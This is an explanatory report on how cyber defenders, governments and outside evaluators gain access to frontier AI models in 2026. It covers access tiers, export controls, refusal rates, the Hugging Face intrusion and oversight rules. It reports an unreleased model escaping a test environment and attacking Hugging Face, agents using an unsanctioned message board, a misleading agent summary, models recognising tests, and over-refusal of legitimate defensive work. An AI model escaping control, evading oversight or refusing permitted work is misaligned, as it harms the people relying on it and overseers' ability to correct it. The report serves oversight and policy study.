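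Existing Glasswing members keep an advantage over newcomers because they move into Specialized Access without a new review for the models they already use. A newcomer must show that it is authorised to test critical systems, not just that it runs critical infrastructure, and must list what it cannot do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews each application for the top tier "in collaboration with the US government", and it can narrow or withdraw anyone's access if it sees activity that breaks its policies. The choices it made in April and June therefore still influence who works with the fewest restrictions.

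Small open-source projects have gained the most from the change. In April, Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and invited maintainers to apply for access through a separate programme. In August it added a $35 million fund, paid in credits, for organisations that help maintainers secure their software. Since October, six months after the first partners got access, individual maintainers have been able to apply for Defense Access, which includes Mythos. They need a paid plan, a government identity document and sometimes a live selfie. Individuals still can't apply for Red Team Access, so a volunteer who wants to write a working exploit to prove how serious a bug is may need help from an organisation that can.

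The results so far are large but hard to audit. Glasswing members reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source code found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these are rated critical or high in severity. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, Anthropic expects the true effect of its own scheme to be at least five times as large, because the data comes from a survey of a limited number of partners. The totals also count flaws whether or not anyone has repaired them, and attackers can still use the unrepaired ones.

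### OpenAI's Daybreak

On 10 August 2026, OpenAI divided its scheme, Daybreak, into two tiers (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the company's general-purpose models without the separate filters that screen ordinary customers' requests. OpenAI recommends this tier to most approved defenders, for work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and checking patches. Daybreak Red adds models specially trained in cybersecurity, for people whose authorised work includes advanced vulnerability research or simulated attacks.

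The tiers differ sharply because a model can refuse a request even when no filter blocks it. OpenAI measured how often its models responded to requests for advanced work, such as chaining several exploits together or getting round a login. GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5% of them with the ordinary filters and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, so Blue makes almost no difference for this kind of request. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specialised model in Daybreak Red, responded to 95.0%. OpenAI chose the requests for being advanced and risky, so the figures do not show how often the models respond to a security team's routine requests.

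In August, Red gave users a better model for only some tasks, but it gave them permission for many more. The specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into working attacks. Sol did better in one test of exploit writing with a limit of 300 turns, and in a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities. OpenAI attributed the latter result to GPT-5.6-Cyber's shorter and less detailed reports.

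Neither tier gave its users the frontier system at that time. Axios reported that OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber days after delaying Astra. Vetted defenders had a less restricted version of an older model, while OpenAI kept a more capable one inside the company.

OpenAI widened the gap between the two tiers on 5 November by launching GPT-6 Cyber. In *GPT‑6 Cyber*, OpenAI describes the model as a tool for finding and confirming exploitable vulnerabilities within limits that researchers set. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, citing other outlets, reports OpenAI's claim that the model beats GPT-6 Astra at most cybersecurity tasks even when Astra does not refuse. If that is right, Red users now have a tool that is more capable as well as less likely to refuse. They received it 63 days after Astra's release began.

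Before the launch, OpenAI used the model to find at least 81 new vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser and to search the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers. The kernel search covered 948 potential issues and cost $1.2 million, or nearly $1,300 each. A search at that price is affordable for Mozilla or Cisco but not for a volunteer who maintains a small software library.

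O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, accepts that restricting the model gives large companies useful time to check their systems. But those companies depend on open-source projects without corporate security budgets, and he argues that vetting customers leaves independent maintainers exposed to other people's automated searches for flaws. He names Mozilla, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks among GPT-6 Cyber's users. Cisco and Palo Alto Networks were also among the first to get access to Anthropic's system in April.

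OpenAI admits approved individuals to both tiers, so his description of the scheme as one for verified corporate accounts is too strong. These individuals are subject to identity checks, monitoring and legal undertakings, and since September they have had to use hardware security keys. The Vanguard USA also reports that OpenAI is using a significant amount of its best computing capacity to find and patch open-source vulnerabilities for free. That may be more useful than an account to a maintainer who has neither the money nor the time to run searches. But OpenAI chooses which projects come first, and someone on each project still has to check the patches.

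OpenAI says that thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak, far more than the number of organisations in Glasswing in June. However, taking part does not guarantee access to the best model. Some researchers complain that Blue's remaining limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without safeguards.

Google has also restricted first access to its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon.

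### The American government and the order of access

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June 2026, hours after Anthropic announced its larger Glasswing, as CyberScoop reported. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, a summary from the law firm Skadden, set out how the order is supposed to work:

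1. Within 60 days, federal agencies develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cybersecurity. The director of the National Security Agency uses them to decide which are "covered frontier models".
2. The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before a broader release.
3. The developer then releases the model to "trusted partners", whom it selects together with the government.
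4. Federal agencies, state and local authorities, and operators of critical infrastructure may also get access. The order's examples of operators include rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

The order puts the government first and certain small defenders ahead of the general public. For everyone else, it could lengthen the release lag by up to 30 days, plus however long the trusted partners have the model to themselves. The extra delay may be shorter if the developer would have spent those weeks testing anyway. All four steps concern testing and release, so the developer's staff could keep using the model throughout.

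Participation is voluntary. The text rules out any reading that would create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Levi and colleagues point out that a company that declines may still find it harder to win government contracts or become a trusted partner itself.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic under export-control law. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that a letter Anthropic received on 12 June required it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos or Fable models, including people in allied countries and its own foreign employees in the United States. According to press reports, an American company had told senior officials that researchers had found a way round the models' safeguards and could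 access their hacking abilities.

Fable 5 had been public for three days when the letter arrived. Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Defenders who had begun to rely on either model lost access, as did any attackers, and switched to an older tool or a competitor's. The worldwide shutdown lasted 18 days, although some organisations regained Mythos 5 sooner.

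On 26 June, Commerce exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved the model for a set of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption did not cover Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards that Anthropic had meant for the public. For a few days, a selected American utility could therefore use the less restricted model, while a hospital abroad could use neither.

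The exemption for employees also matters for oversight inside the company. The first letter applied to foreign safety researchers at Anthropic as well as to outside customers. An export rule can therefore prevent a company's own employees from accessing a system they are supposed to check.

It is doubtful that Commerce had the power to do this. It relied on a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies, and on a rule against exports that might end up with the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown calls it unprecedented to apply that rule to every foreigner in the world. In the letter, Commerce also treated remote use of a model as an export, although three official opinions between 2009 and 2014 had said that using software over the internet was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering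 a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought the department lacked it. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal-technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in stages the same month, without a licence requirement. Mayer Brown quotes the developer's 26 June announcement without naming the company. The developer had shown the models to the government beforehand. At the government's request, it released them first to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to officials. It called this a short-term step towards wider availability within weeks. The government therefore influenced when the public would get the model, although the developer still released it.

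### Access for allied governments

Foreign agencies can get access only if the developer is willing to admit them and the American government is willing to allow it. Even so, several European bodies had gained access by November 2026.

NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, joined Glasswing in June, according to a Financial Times report relayed in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). OpenAI lists more recipients of its own cybersecurity models:

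- NATO's Communications and Information Agency, which supplies NATO's core institutions
- ENISA
- France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI
- national cyber agencies in Germany and Poland

Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation also uses Daybreak to protect civilian infrastructure. OpenAI does not say when each body gained access or which of them have Red, so their release lag is unknown.

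Some of these agencies have produced results that outsiders can check. ENISA used OpenAI's models to find four vulnerabilities in software that EU institutions use, and fixes for all four are public. In a November report, ENISA and CERT-EU, which handles security incidents for those institutions, described a review that used models from several developers to look for flaws in 27 software projects. The projects' maintainers assessed 88 of the suspected flaws and confirmed that 95% were genuine. Poland's CERT Polska found six vulnerabilities in MikroTik's router software. MikroTik released fixes, and CERT Polska confirmed that the fixes stopped attacks it had already observed.

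NATO has processed up to 300 billion tokens a month with OpenAI's tools, which shows that a large institution can get access at that scale. A small country's agency may not have the staff to use that much or the influence to get it. The bodies on OpenAI's list are all European or part of NATO.

An agency that has been given access can still lose it. The June letter made no exception for allies, so ten days after ENISA reportedly joined Glasswing, Anthropic would have needed a US licence to let one of the agency's analysts use Mythos 5. The exemption that followed two weeks later went to partners the US government had approved.

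## Why can defenders with access still be working with a weaker tool?

A defender with an account at an AI company can send requests to a model, but safeguards may block the answers. The defender may also need months to buy the model, approve it and fit it into daily work. Even then, defenders often can't rely on a model as freely as attackers do, because mistakes can damage the systems defenders are meant to protect.

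### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found an intruder in part of its production systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI agent system ran the whole attack and spread through several of the company's computing clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face was already using a language model to sort its security alerts, and the link between several of them revealed the intrusion.

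The responders then had to work out what the intruder had done. They first tried leading commercial models hosted by the providers, but they had to submit large amounts of the attacker's real commands and code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The team switched to GLM-5.2, the open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. AI agents using GLM-5.2 worked through a log of more than 17,000 events. They reconstructed the timeline, listed the traces the intruder had left, identified the credentials it had touched and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

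GLM-5.2 was about a month old and had trailed the closed models by roughly four months on the AI Security Institute's short hacking tasks. Hugging Face therefore did its most urgent work with a weaker tool than the models it could already use for other work.

The only detailed account of the response comes from Hugging Face itself. The company does not name the models that failed or give the number of blocked requests, and its comparison with "days" is an estimate from experience. It also has a commercial interest in the lesson, as Forlini (2026) points out in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told her that responders can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code, or accounts that get flagged, in the middle of an incident. In its disclosure, which is milder, Hugging Face says that the case is not an argument against safeguards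 on hosted models, and advises defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an incident.

When Hugging Face published the disclosure, it did not know which model had attacked it. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) recounts that the attacker was an unreleased OpenAI model that had escaped from a test environment. OpenAI had removed the model's safeguards for the test. It later said that, based on tests after the incident, it believed the safeguards on its public models at the time would have prevented the attack. Safeguards of this kind also blocked part of the investigation. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, mentioned only the effect on the investigation when he argued that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle.

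### Why safeguards block defensive work

A responder who wants to know what a piece of malicious code does will paste the code into a request. An attacker who wants to improve the code may send much the same text. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an even plainer example: a request to scan a private codebase for common weaknesses could be a routine check or the first step of a break-in. The framework rates requests on five properties:

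- how much the answer would contribute to an attack
- how much harm that attack could do
- how much the answer would help defenders
- how often legitimate users make such requests
- how technically complex the request is

These ratings can help a developer decide which kinds of request to allow. They cannot show who sent a particular one.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refuse defenders' requests. It studied 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live systems against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. It counted a reply as a refusal if the model declined, deflected the question or gave only generic advice.

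| Type of request | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| All requests | 12.2% |
| System hardening (closing off ways into a system) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| Containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Without such words | 11.2% |
| Stating that the user had authorisation | 21.8% |
| Without such a statement | 11.6% |

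Words associated with attacks nearly tripled the refusal rate, but judging by the refusal rates, only about one request in twenty contained them, so most refused requests had none of those words. Campbell and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict which requests the models would refuse. A classifier given only whether a request contained attack-related words or a claim of authorisation scored 0.57, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One given a numerical representation of the request's whole meaning scored 0.83. The models seem to have refused requests that resembled harmful ones in meaning, and much of a defender's work resembles an attack in this way.

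Models refused more often when defenders said they were authorised. When the researchers reworded those requests to remove the claim, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. One explanation they suggest is that attackers often pose as security researchers, so models may have learned to treat such claims as a trick. A person who is refused can reword the request, but an autonomous defensive agent may not, and Campbell and colleagues warn that it could leave a system exposed while reporting that the job is done.

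Today's refusal rates may be quite different, because the three models in the study (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B) all date from 2024. Claude refused 19.5% of requests and Llama refused 6.6%. None of the three refused any log analysis, which the hosted models blocked at Hugging Face. The difference may be because the students' requests included less real attack code, or because the commercial models of 2026 had stricter filters.

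### What identity checks change

An attacker can easily claim to be authorised, but a verified identity is harder to fake. The provider also knows who is asking, and users who misuse the model risk losing their accounts. OpenAI therefore applies stronger vetting to more powerful or permissive models.

Vetting a person does not establish what each request is for. A thief may take over an approved account, or an approved tester may test systems that the client has not agreed to. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) lists protections against stolen credentials and monitoring for unauthorised actions among GPT-6 Cyber's safeguards.

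Verification also takes time, so it mainly helps defenders who apply before they need access. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for its lowest tier within two days, which is quick for a routine application but slow for a responder facing an intruder who spreads through a network over a weekend.

OpenAI opened its Daybreak Blue tier 25 days after Hugging Face's disclosure and recommended it for incident response, among other tasks. Blue removes the ordinary filters, which OpenAI acknowledged could block legitimate defensive work. For the Red tier, OpenAI also reduced the model's trained refusals, after researchers complained that GPT-5.5-Cyber kept refusing requests. In a test of advanced security work, GPT-5.5-Cyber completed only 57.3% of requests, while its successor completed 95.0%.

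OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses fewer harmless requests in general than GPT-5.6 Sol. In cybersecurity, however, OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably, and it planned to give the model's advanced abilities to a group of testers before giving them to Blue users. An ordinary customer might therefore get more help with most work but still be refused help when analysing an attack.

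The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that researchers have complained about Blue's limits. Their complaints are justified for advanced work, since Blue barely improved on the ordinary model in the same test. For example, Blue refuses to provide a tool that gets round a Mac's password store and reads a browser's saved cookies. A team with permission to simulate an attack might need such a tool, but a responder reading logs normally would not. Even approval for Red does not guarantee access to the newest model, because OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Cyber only to selected Red customers.

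Bianco calls the burden these refusals put on defenders a "safety penalty". He writes for Talos, the threat-research arm of Cisco, which sells security products and has early access to both companies' restricted models. He argues that security teams now rely on a few AI providers for much of their work, so each refusal leaves an analyst to do the job by hand. Attackers can avoid the penalty by choosing an open-weight model with few restrictions or by stripping out its safety training. Defenders used to accept refusals because hosted models were much more capable, but he thinks open-weight models have closed most of that gap in reasoning. He recommends that teams track how often their models refuse and keep a fallback that won't refuse.

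Bianco is right that a refusal slows defenders down, but his main example is weaker than he suggests. He writes that switching to GLM-5.2 delayed Hugging Face's response, but Hugging Face reports no such delay and stresses how fast the work went. In computer security, open-weight models still trailed closed ones by several months. A defender who switches to an open model only when the hosted one refuses keeps the better tool for everything else. However, Bianco concedes that most security teams lack the computing power and skilled staff to run such powerful models themselves.

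The fallback may also depend on government policy. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* reported in July that the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models. Law-abiding defenders could lose the fallback under such a ban, while criminals could keep the copies they already had.

### From permission to daily use

The adoption delay begins once a provider has approved a defender, and some of it is clerical. According to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide for Daybreak, an organisation's administrator has to enable the scheme for a project and then enable the particular model. Someone then has to create or refresh the project's access keys, complete the list of approved users and set the spending limits. A small company might finish this in an afternoon, but a large one may need several departments to agree.

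Purchasing and security approval can take much longer, particularly in government, and the delay matters more when new models appear every few months. Suppose an agency needs six months to buy and approve a model, then starts again with the newest one on the market each time it finishes. Each model is six months old when staff begin to use it and a year old when its replacement arrives. On average, the agency is nine months behind the newest public model, not counting the time the developer used the model internally.

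Confidential data can rule out a hosted model. Hugging Face's logs contained credentials, and running GLM-5.2 in-house also kept these and the attacker's data inside the company. Some customers of AI companies insist on *zero data retention*, meaning the provider does not keep their conversations. This makes misuse harder to detect when someone spreads it over many harmless-looking requests.

Anthropic has tried to meet both needs with a system that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 2 September that the company had introduced the system, and *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that it reached public beta in late November. The system looks for misuse across many requests while the conversation data stays in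 the customer's own cloud. That may satisfy a bank whose rules concern where data is stored. Defenders who are not allowed to send data to an outside model at all still need an open-weight model that runs on their own machines, and those models lag behind the frontier.

Running costs are another obstacle. OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel cost $1.2 million, and OpenAI now offers defenders $1 billion in credits on its *Daybreak* page. The credits would pay for more than 800 searches at that price, but not for the staff who have to read the findings and install the repairs.

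A team that runs an open-weight model pays for hardware instead of paying a provider. In the comments on Hugging Face's disclosure, one reader asked whether a team without a server full of top-end processors could analyse such an attack. Another replied that four of Nvidia's small Spark computers could run GLM-5.2 well enough. Neither reported testing this, and the team would still need someone who could set up the machines and check the results.

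A team without these skills can buy a product that already contains the model. OpenAI lets approved partners build its cybersecurity models into their products and managed services, and Axios names Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks among them. The customer avoids most of the technical work but has to wait for the vendor to adopt each new model.

### The unequal need for reliability

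Even when attackers and defenders get the same model on the same day, defenders may not be able to start using it as soon. Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) argue in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* that AI will help attackers more in the short term, partly because attackers lose less when they make mistakes. An attacker needs only one success and can usually rerun or adjust a failed attempt easily, while a defender has to guard against every threat. A false alarm from a detection system may interrupt normal work, and a missed intrusion may cause the rest of the defence to fail. An automatic patch has to remove the flaw without breaking anything else.

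An attacker's tool that succeeds in only 5% of attempts has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95^50) of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts. A defender's tool that writes a correct patch 95% of the time has only about an 8% chance (0.95^50) of getting 50 patches all correct. So the defender's tool needs supervision, even though its success rate is far higher than that of a tool an attacker would find useful.

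For the same reason, a tool with a given benchmark score can be more useful to an attacker than to a defender. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a given weakness in a remote target. An attacker would find a tool that works about half the time very useful, but a hospital could not install patches that were right only that often.

Like attackers, defenders can discard failed attempts, provided they catch them before installing a patch. But checking a patch is harder than checking an attack. An attacker can run an exploit and see whether it works. A defender has to confirm that the patch stops every version of the attack and that all the software relying on the old behaviour still runs. Guo and colleagues expect people to stay involved in that checking. Failures can also hurt attackers. At Hugging Face, the intruder's own activity produced the alerts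 that exposed it.

Needing higher reliability can delay defenders by months. Suppose that a model succeeds half the time on tasks eight times as long as those on which it succeeds 99% of the time. If these task lengths double every four months, a new model will be able to do at 99% what today's does at 50% after three doublings, or one year. So with the same model, an attacker who accepts a 50% success rate can start today, while a defender who needs 99% without human checking has to wait a year. The ratio of eight is illustrative, but any ratio above one produces a delay. Human checking lets the defender start sooner, but the work then goes only as fast as people can check it.

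Defenders must also prevent their own tools from causing harm. In tests without special instructions, GPT-6 Cyber exploited an out-of-bounds service about seven times in every 10,000. With safety instructions, it never did. A security firm could face a lawsuit over a single lapse that a criminal would hardly care about. OpenAI advises Daybreak customers to run security work in isolated environments, without access to sensitive production systems or the open internet. It also encourages users of its coding tool to turn on a mode that reviews risky actions and can block them. These precautions are sensible, but isolation keeps the model away from the live systems that a responder may most need to examine.

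Guo and colleagues suggest that attackers and defenders using AI may find different flaws in the same program, because a model's output varies from one run to the next. If defenders have repaired 90% of a program's flaws and an attacker independently finds ten of the original set at random, the chance that at least one of those ten is still unrepaired is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. The risk is smaller if both sides tend to find the same flaws first.

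Attackers may lose some of their advantage. Guo and colleagues think that defenders could gain the advantage in the long run through automatically verified patches and software designed to rule out whole classes of flaw. They wrote in 2025, when AI did little of the repair work. The news site TestingCatalog reported that OpenAI updated its Codex Security tool in June 2026 to confirm suspected flaws and write patches for them. GPT-6 Cyber also proposed patches for some of the flaws it found in Firefox, and Mozilla has since released fixes for many of them.

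Even when a patch is written faster, organisations still have to test it, resolve conflicts with other software, install it everywhere and check the result. Some old systems never receive a patch. Meanwhile, attackers can study a published patch to find out what it repairs and then target anyone who has not installed it. Guo and colleagues cite an average of 471 days for hospital systems to put a fix in place, about four and a half times the 105 days between Anthropic's first internal use of Mythos and the public release of Fable 5. A hospital that slow would gain little from getting a new model a month earlier unless it also installed the resulting fixes sooner.

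## What can outside overseers and the public see of the newest systems?

An overseer may be allowed to study the newest system but have no equally capable AI to help. A large AI system produces far more records than people can read, so overseers need AI to search them.

### Studying a strong system with a weaker one

Three outside researchers, two from METR and one, Ryan Greenblatt, from Redwood Research, were in roughly this position when they investigated OpenAI's side of the Hugging Face attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says they spent six days on OpenAI's premises. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI first allowed two days, then invited them back twice. About 1,200 AI agents had used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July, the period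 OpenAI defined as in scope. Even if all three researchers were there for all six days, each would have had to review about 67 agents a day to cover them all.

The researchers therefore gave much of the reading to other AI agents, although they warn in their report that these have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, according to Mother Jones. Most of the analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI had already released and that had played a small part in the attack. One agent described a plainly deceptive action so mildly that its summary was misleading, although the researchers found no evidence that this was deliberate. The researchers could read what the unreleased model behind most of the attack had written, but they could not run new tests on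 it. OpenAI had deactivated it and said that its own researchers could not use it either.

Overseers inside a company may also rely on an older model, because they understand it better or because it is cheaper to run.

### METR's assessment of four companies

From 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally, in what is probably the broadest outside examination so far. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw *chains of thought*, the unedited reasoning that a model writes out as it works. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. METR concluded that these agents could plausibly have started a small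 *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very hard to stop.

Most outside evaluations cover a single model shortly before its release. METR instead assessed whole companies at a given time, so it could review an internal model even if the developer never meant to sell it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls this approach much more promising for judging the risk from misaligned AI, which can do harm before release.

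The companies had no right to approve the public report. They saw a draft one week before publication, and METR made small corrections and additions in response to their comments. But the agreement gave them other powers:

- Until a company had approved the non-public information about it for publication, it could leave the exercise at any point and for any reason, and METR would not disclose that it had taken part.
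- A company could remove or anonymise any non-public information about itself. METR mentioned this in the report only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

METR says that under these terms the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". METR depends on good relations with the companies, and it admits that this influenced smaller decisions too. It contested relatively few redactions, sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither firmly defensible nor important to the assessment, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

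Readers of the report therefore know that four companies stayed to the end, but not whether a fifth left. A company with alarming results would have had the most reason to leave, so silent exit may make the industry look safer than it is. The report also gives a regulator little help in identifying which of the four supervises its agents worst. METR stands by its conclusions and states that, beyond what the report notes, the companies removed nothing else important to those conclusions, but outsiders cannot check this themselves.

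The report came out on 19 May, nine weeks after the assessment period ended. METR expected rogue deployments to become much harder to stop in the following months, and it tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. There is no public sign of a repeat so far, though one could be under way. METR's investigation at OpenAI in the summer and its study of Anthropic in the autumn each covered one company and a narrower question.

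### The usual terms for evaluators

Outside evaluators usually have little time with a new model and limited access to it. METR had three weeks with GPT-5 before its release in 2025, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2026, some testers said they were getting days instead of the weeks they used to get, Axios reported in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Many of them share a single connection to a new model with other testers, and it limits how many requests they can send. They soon hit the limit and cannot finish a large evaluation before the release date.

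Testing the newest systems has become expensive. Stronger models have to be tested on longer tasks, which use more computing power, and they do so well on routine hacking tests that their scores no longer distinguish them. The evaluation company EquiStamp told Axios that a client wanted a harder test in which models must find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. To build it responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. In the Hugging Face investigation, the analysis agents alone used about $400,000 worth of tokens, which OpenAI provided.

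METR accepts donations but no payment for its evaluations, though it does accept access and free tokens from the companies it evaluates. Lawrence Chan, a former METR employee, told Axios that evaluators have to stay on good terms with a company because it gives access voluntarily. He attributes the short testing periods and limited connections to this dependence. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has also struggled to hire enough researchers, so more money would not remove all the limits.

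More access would not settle every question. Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to real work. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to learn much beyond the specific setting of a test. An evaluator who gets a new model for a few days before release has little time to vary the setting.

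Government institutes have more standing than a small nonprofit, but much of their access also depends on voluntary agreements. *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models before and after release. The institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), received early access to OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent in 2025. CAISI found two new vulnerabilities, which OpenAI fixed within one business day of the reports.

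The UK's AI Security Institute had deeper access. According to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*, OpenAI gave it prototypes, internal policies and models with some protections removed, so it could test safeguards against biological misuse. The institute also saw the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models, met the company weekly and sent it more than a dozen vulnerability reports. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, add that both institutes tested non-public versions of the filters that OpenAI and Anthropic use to block dangerous requests.

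All this work made products safer and shows that a developer can share sensitive material with a government without obvious harm. But it mainly concerned what customers might do with a model. The institutes learned much less about what developers were doing with their own models, and the American executive order of June 2026 also deals only with access before release.

### What the law requires about internal use

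California, New York and the European Union require developers to describe the risks of using their AI systems internally, but give regulators only limited means to check those descriptions.

| Rules | Regular reports on internal use | Deadline for reporting serious incidents |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Confidential summary of risk assessments, every three months or on another reasonable schedule | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
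| New York's RAISE Act | As in California | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is such a risk |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A general description of safety processes; a detailed report on each model placed on the market | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

California's law, signed in September 2025, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a plan for assessing and managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets round human oversight. They must also review their safeguards when they decide to release a model or to "use it extensively internally". New York's RAISE Act, signed three months later, has nearly the same text.

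The European rules are harder to apply. The AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its "own use", which Kwon and Casper read as including internal deployment in the EU. They think the exemption for scientific research is too narrow to cover a company that uses AI to speed up its commercial development. The code of practice, which binds only the companies that sign it, requires a description of how a model has been used, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. But that description is part of the detailed report that a company must provide when it places the model on the market. One of the act's recitals suggests that a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. If so, the report might also be due for some internal models, but nobody has tested this reading.

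The first problem in Kwon and Casper's analysis of the rules as of January 2026 is establishing when the duties begin. Neither American state defines "extensively", so a company could argue that months of daily use by its staff are still part of development. A model used inside a company may also pass gradually from experiment to everyday tool, without the launch date that a released product has.

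The second problem is that internal models change between reports. Kwon and Casper give the example of a model that a company assesses in January, then retrains and connects to new tools every day in February. By March it may be much more capable. The company decides which changes are large enough to disclose, and it may judge each one too small. Even a new model can go unreported until the next report is due. Suppose Anthropic had filed a quarterly summary on 23 February 2026, the day before its staff began to use Mythos Preview. The next one would have been due in late May, almost seven weeks after the company announced the model. Delaney and colleagues recommend a new risk report whenever a company begins internal use of a substantially more capable or riskier model, which would close this gap.

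Regulators also cannot check what they receive. California and New York get summaries without the underlying test data, and neither state's law provides for independent verification. Large developers must register in New York, so the state will know which companies to ask, but the register does not list the models they use internally. European officials can request more documents, but only if they know there is something to request. Customers, journalists and rival companies would tell them about a released model, but they may learn about an internal one only after an accident or from a whistleblower. California's law protects employees responsible for critical safety risks who report concerns, but New York's does not. Kwon and Casper compare this oversight with that of nuclear power, where the regulator has its own inspectors at the plant.

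None of these reports gives an overseer a better tool. An official who receives a ten-page summary has too little material for even a very good AI model to analyze.

### The embedded-evaluator pledges

In September 2026, AI companies voluntarily promised more outside oversight than the law required. On 12 September, Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would bring in independent evaluators with access comparable to an employee's, allowing them to observe training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and uses its models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same. On 29 September, the heads of six companies signed a White House accord, which NPR notes is voluntary. It included a weaker promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

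Anthropic had named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator by early October, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic pays for it directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses. Accenture is a poor choice by that standard. Anthropic was also discussing trials with nonprofits that would use their own funding. No findings from Accenture appear to be public yet.

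In October, early in its preparations, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, sets out the terms.

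| Assessor | Task | Length | Main limit |
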